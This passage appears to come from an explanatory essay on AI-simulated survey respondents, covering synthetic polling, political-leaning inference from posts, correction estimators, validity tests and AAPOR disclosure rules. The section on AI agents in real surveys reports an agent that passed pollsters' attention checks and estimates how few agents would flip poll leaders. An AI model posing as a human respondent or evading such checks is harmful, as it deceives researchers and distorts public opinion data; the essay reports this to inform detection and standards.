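The Ash Center essay predicts that politicians will soon ask a chatbot what people think instead of waiting for a survey. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, worries that if leaders learn the public's views from AI and repeat them to the public, people's shared sense of reality will have something artificial at its core. 50+1 describes a similar loop in which simulations learn from polls that contain simulated answers.

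There is little evidence so far that simulated opinion has changed a policy. The closest case is the Heartland Forward campaign. In its press release, Heartland Forward claimed "a clear national mandate" and reported that two thirds preferred state-based initiatives. Olivia Walton, the centre's founder, told Axios that a national effort would be less well received than the campaign's state-led plan. Heartland Forward may have preferred a state-led plan anyway, but it used simulated answers to claim public support four months before the July poll of real voters.

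The danger is greater for groups that models describe badly. Pew found especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults in its test, and Heartland Forward published separate results for Black and rural respondents. Rothschild and colleagues suspect that simulations are least accurate for the populations that cost most to survey, which are also where simulation would save the most money. A health agency that used simulated awareness levels to decide where to run a campaign could easily choose the wrong places.

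### Guessing a person's party from their posts

The same associations between people and opinions let a model infer someone's politics from their writing. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. They used 3,511 users of a debating site who had stated their party, and about 2,000 Reddit users, whom they labelled by whether other members of a conservative or a Democratic forum had approved of their comments.

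GPT-4o could infer people's political leaning better than chance from Reddit posts that weren't about politics. Its F1 score was 0.606 on single texts, each made up of one user's comments in one forum, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The score rose to 0.799 when Lee and colleagues combined only the model's most confident guesses about each user. Posts about religion or economics revealed more than posts about sports or music, and names such as Taylor Swift and Tesla also helped. Accuracy would be lower for a random person, because the test left out independents and used people popular in partisan forums, who are probably easier to classify than most.

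A model's activations might reveal more than its answers. Tam's probe identified the party behind politicians' tweets much better than Llama 3.1 8B did when asked, but neither study tested a probe on ordinary users. If one worked, training a model to refuse such questions would offer little protection, because a probe doesn't need the model to answer.

### AI agents in real surveys

AI can also distort polls of real people. In 2025 Westwood, a researcher at Dartmouth, built an AI agent that completed online surveys. According to Digital Watch's *Poll manipulation by AI threatens democratic accuracy, according to a new study*, the agent passed nearly all the attention tests that pollsters use to catch careless or automated respondents. Between 10 and 52 such agents would have been enough to change who led in seven national polls before the 2024 election, according to the press report *AIs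 could turn opinion polls into gibberish*.

Those numbers are small because the leads were small. Each poll had about 1,600 respondents, so 52 false answers for one candidate shift the margin by about 3 points, and 10 shift it by 0.6. The same number of false answers couldn't reverse a 10-point lead, though they could still distort results for a small subgroup. Money is another motive besides political manipulation, since many online panels pay people for completing surveys.

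Rothschild and colleagues distinguish this fraud from milder uses, such as using AI to tidy up a written answer. Instructions and disclosure may be enough for milder uses, but fraud requires detection and stricter procedures. Pew's Courtney Kennedy argues that rigorous polls remain reliable, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). A randomly selected panel is harder to infiltrate than one anybody can join, although an invited member could still let an AI agent answer.

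### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Researchers who want to use simulated answers in an estimate of real opinion can interview a small sample of people, simulate the same people, and use the difference to correct a larger simulation. Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *QuEst*, describe a general form of this method, *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. For an average, it is

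estimate = mean simulated answer + mean of (human answer − simulated answer)

The first mean covers the large simulation, and the second covers only the people interviewed.

Suppose 10,000 simulated answers to a yes/no question average 0.62. The researcher also interviews 500 people, whose answers average 0.55, while their own simulations average 0.61. The simulation is therefore 0.06 too high for these people, and the corrected estimate is

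0.62 + (0.55 − 0.61) = 0.56

This is one point above the interview result. The simulations of the 500 people averaged 0.61, compared with 0.62 for the whole population, which suggests that the sample slightly overrepresented the kinds of people who tend to say no.

The correction removes the simulation's average error but adds little precision. The squared standard error is approximately

(variance of simulated answers ÷ 10,000) + (variance of the human−simulated differences ÷ 500)

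If the second variance, the residual variance, is 0.20, the total variance is 0.236/10,000 + 0.20/500 ≈ 0.00042. The standard error is then about 0.021, compared with about 0.022 for the interviews alone. A residual variance of 0.20 means that the simulation is right for about 80% of individuals, yet the 10,000 simulated answers add about as much precision as 84 extra interviews.

Deng and colleagues' version multiplies both simulated terms by a weight λ, so that the estimate relies less on a poor simulation. The worked example uses λ = 1, while λ = 0 ignores the simulation. Choosing the weight that minimises the variance gives λ ≈ 0.57 here:

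| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 interviews alone | 0.550 | 0.022 |
| Correction with λ = 1 | 0.560 | 0.021 |
| Correction with λ = 0.57 | 0.556 | 0.018 |
| Counting all 10,500 answers as respondents | 0.617 | 0.005 (wrong) |

Simply adding AI agents to a human sample is dangerous because, as the last row shows, it produces the least accurate estimate and makes that estimate look the most precise.

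With the tuned weight, the simulation is worth roughly 250 extra interviews. The gain depends on how well simulated answers track differences between people. In this example, the correlation between people's real and simulated answers is 0.59. If the correlation were 0.197, as it was for the Columbia digital twins, the 10,000 simulations would be worth about 19 extra interviews.

The method assumes that the people interviewed and the people simulated come from the same population. If Trump supporters are less likely to take part, as in the 2020 ANES, the corrected estimate will have the same error. The method also requires using the same model, version and prompt for both sets of simulations, and not tuning the simulation on the 500 answers used to correct it. AI agents in the human sample would also undermine the correction.

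Correcting the overall estimate doesn't correct the estimate for each subgroup. If 50 of the 500 people live in rural areas, the rural correction alone has a standard error of about 0.063, assuming the same residual variance.

Internal readings could replace the simulated answers in the formula. Deng and colleagues note that these methods require no knowledge of the model behind the predictions, so they work with any number computed the same way for every person. But an internal reading would help only if it predicted differences between people better than the simulated answers do. If a probe gives everyone the same estimate, 0.56, the formula becomes 0.56 + (0.55 − 0.56) = 0.55, which is just the interview result. The correction already removes errors in the average, so a probe that is better only at predicting the average adds nothing. In Robbani's tests on Mistral-7B, nearly all of the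 probe's advantage was in predicting the average.

### Checking a simulation before relying on it

*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two inexpensive tests that can help a researcher decide whether a simulation is worth pursuing before paying for interviews. Both apply to answers on a rating scale. The first checks logical consistency, much like the structural consistency that Li, Li and Qiu tested. When a model rates a claim as an average person, its rating should fall between the ratings it gives as a man and as a woman. The second checks whether differences between groups in the model's answers match what people who know the subject expect.

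They applied the tests to nine models that simulated opinions about potential misinformation, using persona prompts, fine-tuning and examples in the prompt. No combination passed both tests.

In a more detailed 2025 version of the paper, Neumann and colleagues tested older models on 160 claims. They expected men and women to differ on claims about abortion but to agree on harmless ones such as "A circle is round." The three versions of GPT-3.5 produced a gap between simulated men and women on both kinds of claim. GPT-4 produced no gap on the harmless claims and almost none on abortion. The 2025 version also included a third test, whether answers stay stable when the developer updates the model. When GPT-3.5 answered as a man, its average rating of the abortion claims changed by 1.25 points between June and November 2023.

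These tests can expose a bad simulation, but a simulation can pass them and still be inaccurate. For example, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 produced the expected difference between men and women on abortion, but the gap was 2.09 points, while the human data imply a gap of about 0.95. The second test could also lead a researcher to reject a correct result because it was surprising, and finding surprising results is a large part of the reason for asking the public.

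*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a political party should use simulation depends first on the purpose of its research. If a party wants a focus group to show how people make sense of an issue as they talk to one another, the paper rules out simulation, however low the stakes, because simulated participants are too agreeable, drift out of character and suppress minority views.

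They are more permissive when a party only wants to compare messages or options. Invented personas are acceptable for internal brainstorming, but the more harm a wrong answer could do, the more closely the simulation must be based on data about actual voters. For the most consequential decisions, the party may use a simulation to choose what to test, but should check with people before acting. Novelli told Karpas that whether to enter an alliance is one such decision.

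They also warn of "results shopping", in which a faction runs simulations until one supports its position. Party factions have leaked selected findings from human focus groups too, but each additional group takes time to recruit. Simulations run so quickly that a strategist could try hundreds of set-ups in an afternoon. Cummins' simulations of the same 85 people produced both negative and strongly positive correlations, so someone could have found support for almost any conclusion. Fixing the prompts and the number of runs in advance would make results shopping much harder.

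### What publishers now have to disclose

AAPOR's members amended its ethics code in June 2026, three months after the Heartland Forward release. Under the amended *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), only human beings count as participants or respondents, and researchers should not use "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI. Anyone who includes AI-generated cases in a study of public opinion must identify them as such.

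When researchers release results, they must also disclose

- whether the sample was random, opt-in, AI-generated or a combination
- how they generated any AI responses
- the number of human responses
- what they used AI for, and where they checked its output
- the limitations of the design, including those of any AI tools

They should make a reasonable effort to put this information where readers can find it without following several links. Heartland Forward's note would not have been enough by this standard, because it described the simulation as polling and did not explain how Aaru had generated the answers.

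AAPOR describes its code as a standard for all survey researchers, but only AAPOR members pledge to follow it, and it doesn't bind newsrooms. The code also doesn't explicitly require researchers to disclose how many simulations they ran before choosing which to publish, so it does little to stop them from publishing only the results they prefer.

Disclosure also depends on honesty, and access to data can expose false claims that a disclosure form would not. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted in October 2026 to fabricating survey data, after 50+1 had examined its raw data and asked for comment. Several major aggregators, including the *New York Times*, had used the firm's numbers, and AI platforms had repeated them in answers about 15 midterm races. Wedgewood's admission did not mention simulated respondents.

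### Which uses each side accepts

Supporters and critics mostly agree about using models to test questionnaires. Rothschild and colleagues describe researchers who have a model complete a draft survey many times to find confusing wording or questions that lead nowhere. A false alarm does little harm, and people still answer the final version. Rothschild and colleagues consider it riskier to fill in missing answers, and riskiest to replace respondents altogether. They also prefer the term "synthetic responses" to "synthetic samples", because the method doesn't sample anyone.

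Among supporters of simulation, Anthis and colleagues hope that complete studies will eventually be possible without human subjects, while Gong and colleagues see simulation mainly as a supplement to polls. The Ash Center essay describes a future with instant, detailed information about public opinion, but notes that this could add to worries about quality. In market research, Courtright writes in *Code in Action*, for the trade body the Insights Association, that its guidance is meant neither to slow innovation nor to endorse it uncritically.

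Critics object most to simulation in politics and government. Verian's *What is “Synthetic Sample”* rejects it as a replacement for people in social research, and the company promises to keep real people's views central to work that informs public policy. Porter accepts that a simulated answer can be a useful prediction, but argues that politics changes faster than people's views of household products, so past patterns predict it less well. Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research*, take seriously the risk of replacing respondents but point out that survey research has adapted to new technology before.

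The sides disagree most about polls that combine human and simulated answers. 50+1 excludes these and fully simulated polls from its averages, partly on the grounds that simulations share sources and therefore errors. If four polls have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 points, their average has an error with a standard deviation of 2 points, but if four simulations are all 4 points too high, their average is also 4 points too high.

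That objection is strong against a pollster who counts AI agents as respondents, but weaker against the corrected estimator, which removes the average error and whose uncertainty depends mainly on the number of people interviewed. The publisher of such an estimate would still have to meet AAPOR's disclosure rules, and in the worked example would report 500 respondents, not 10,500.
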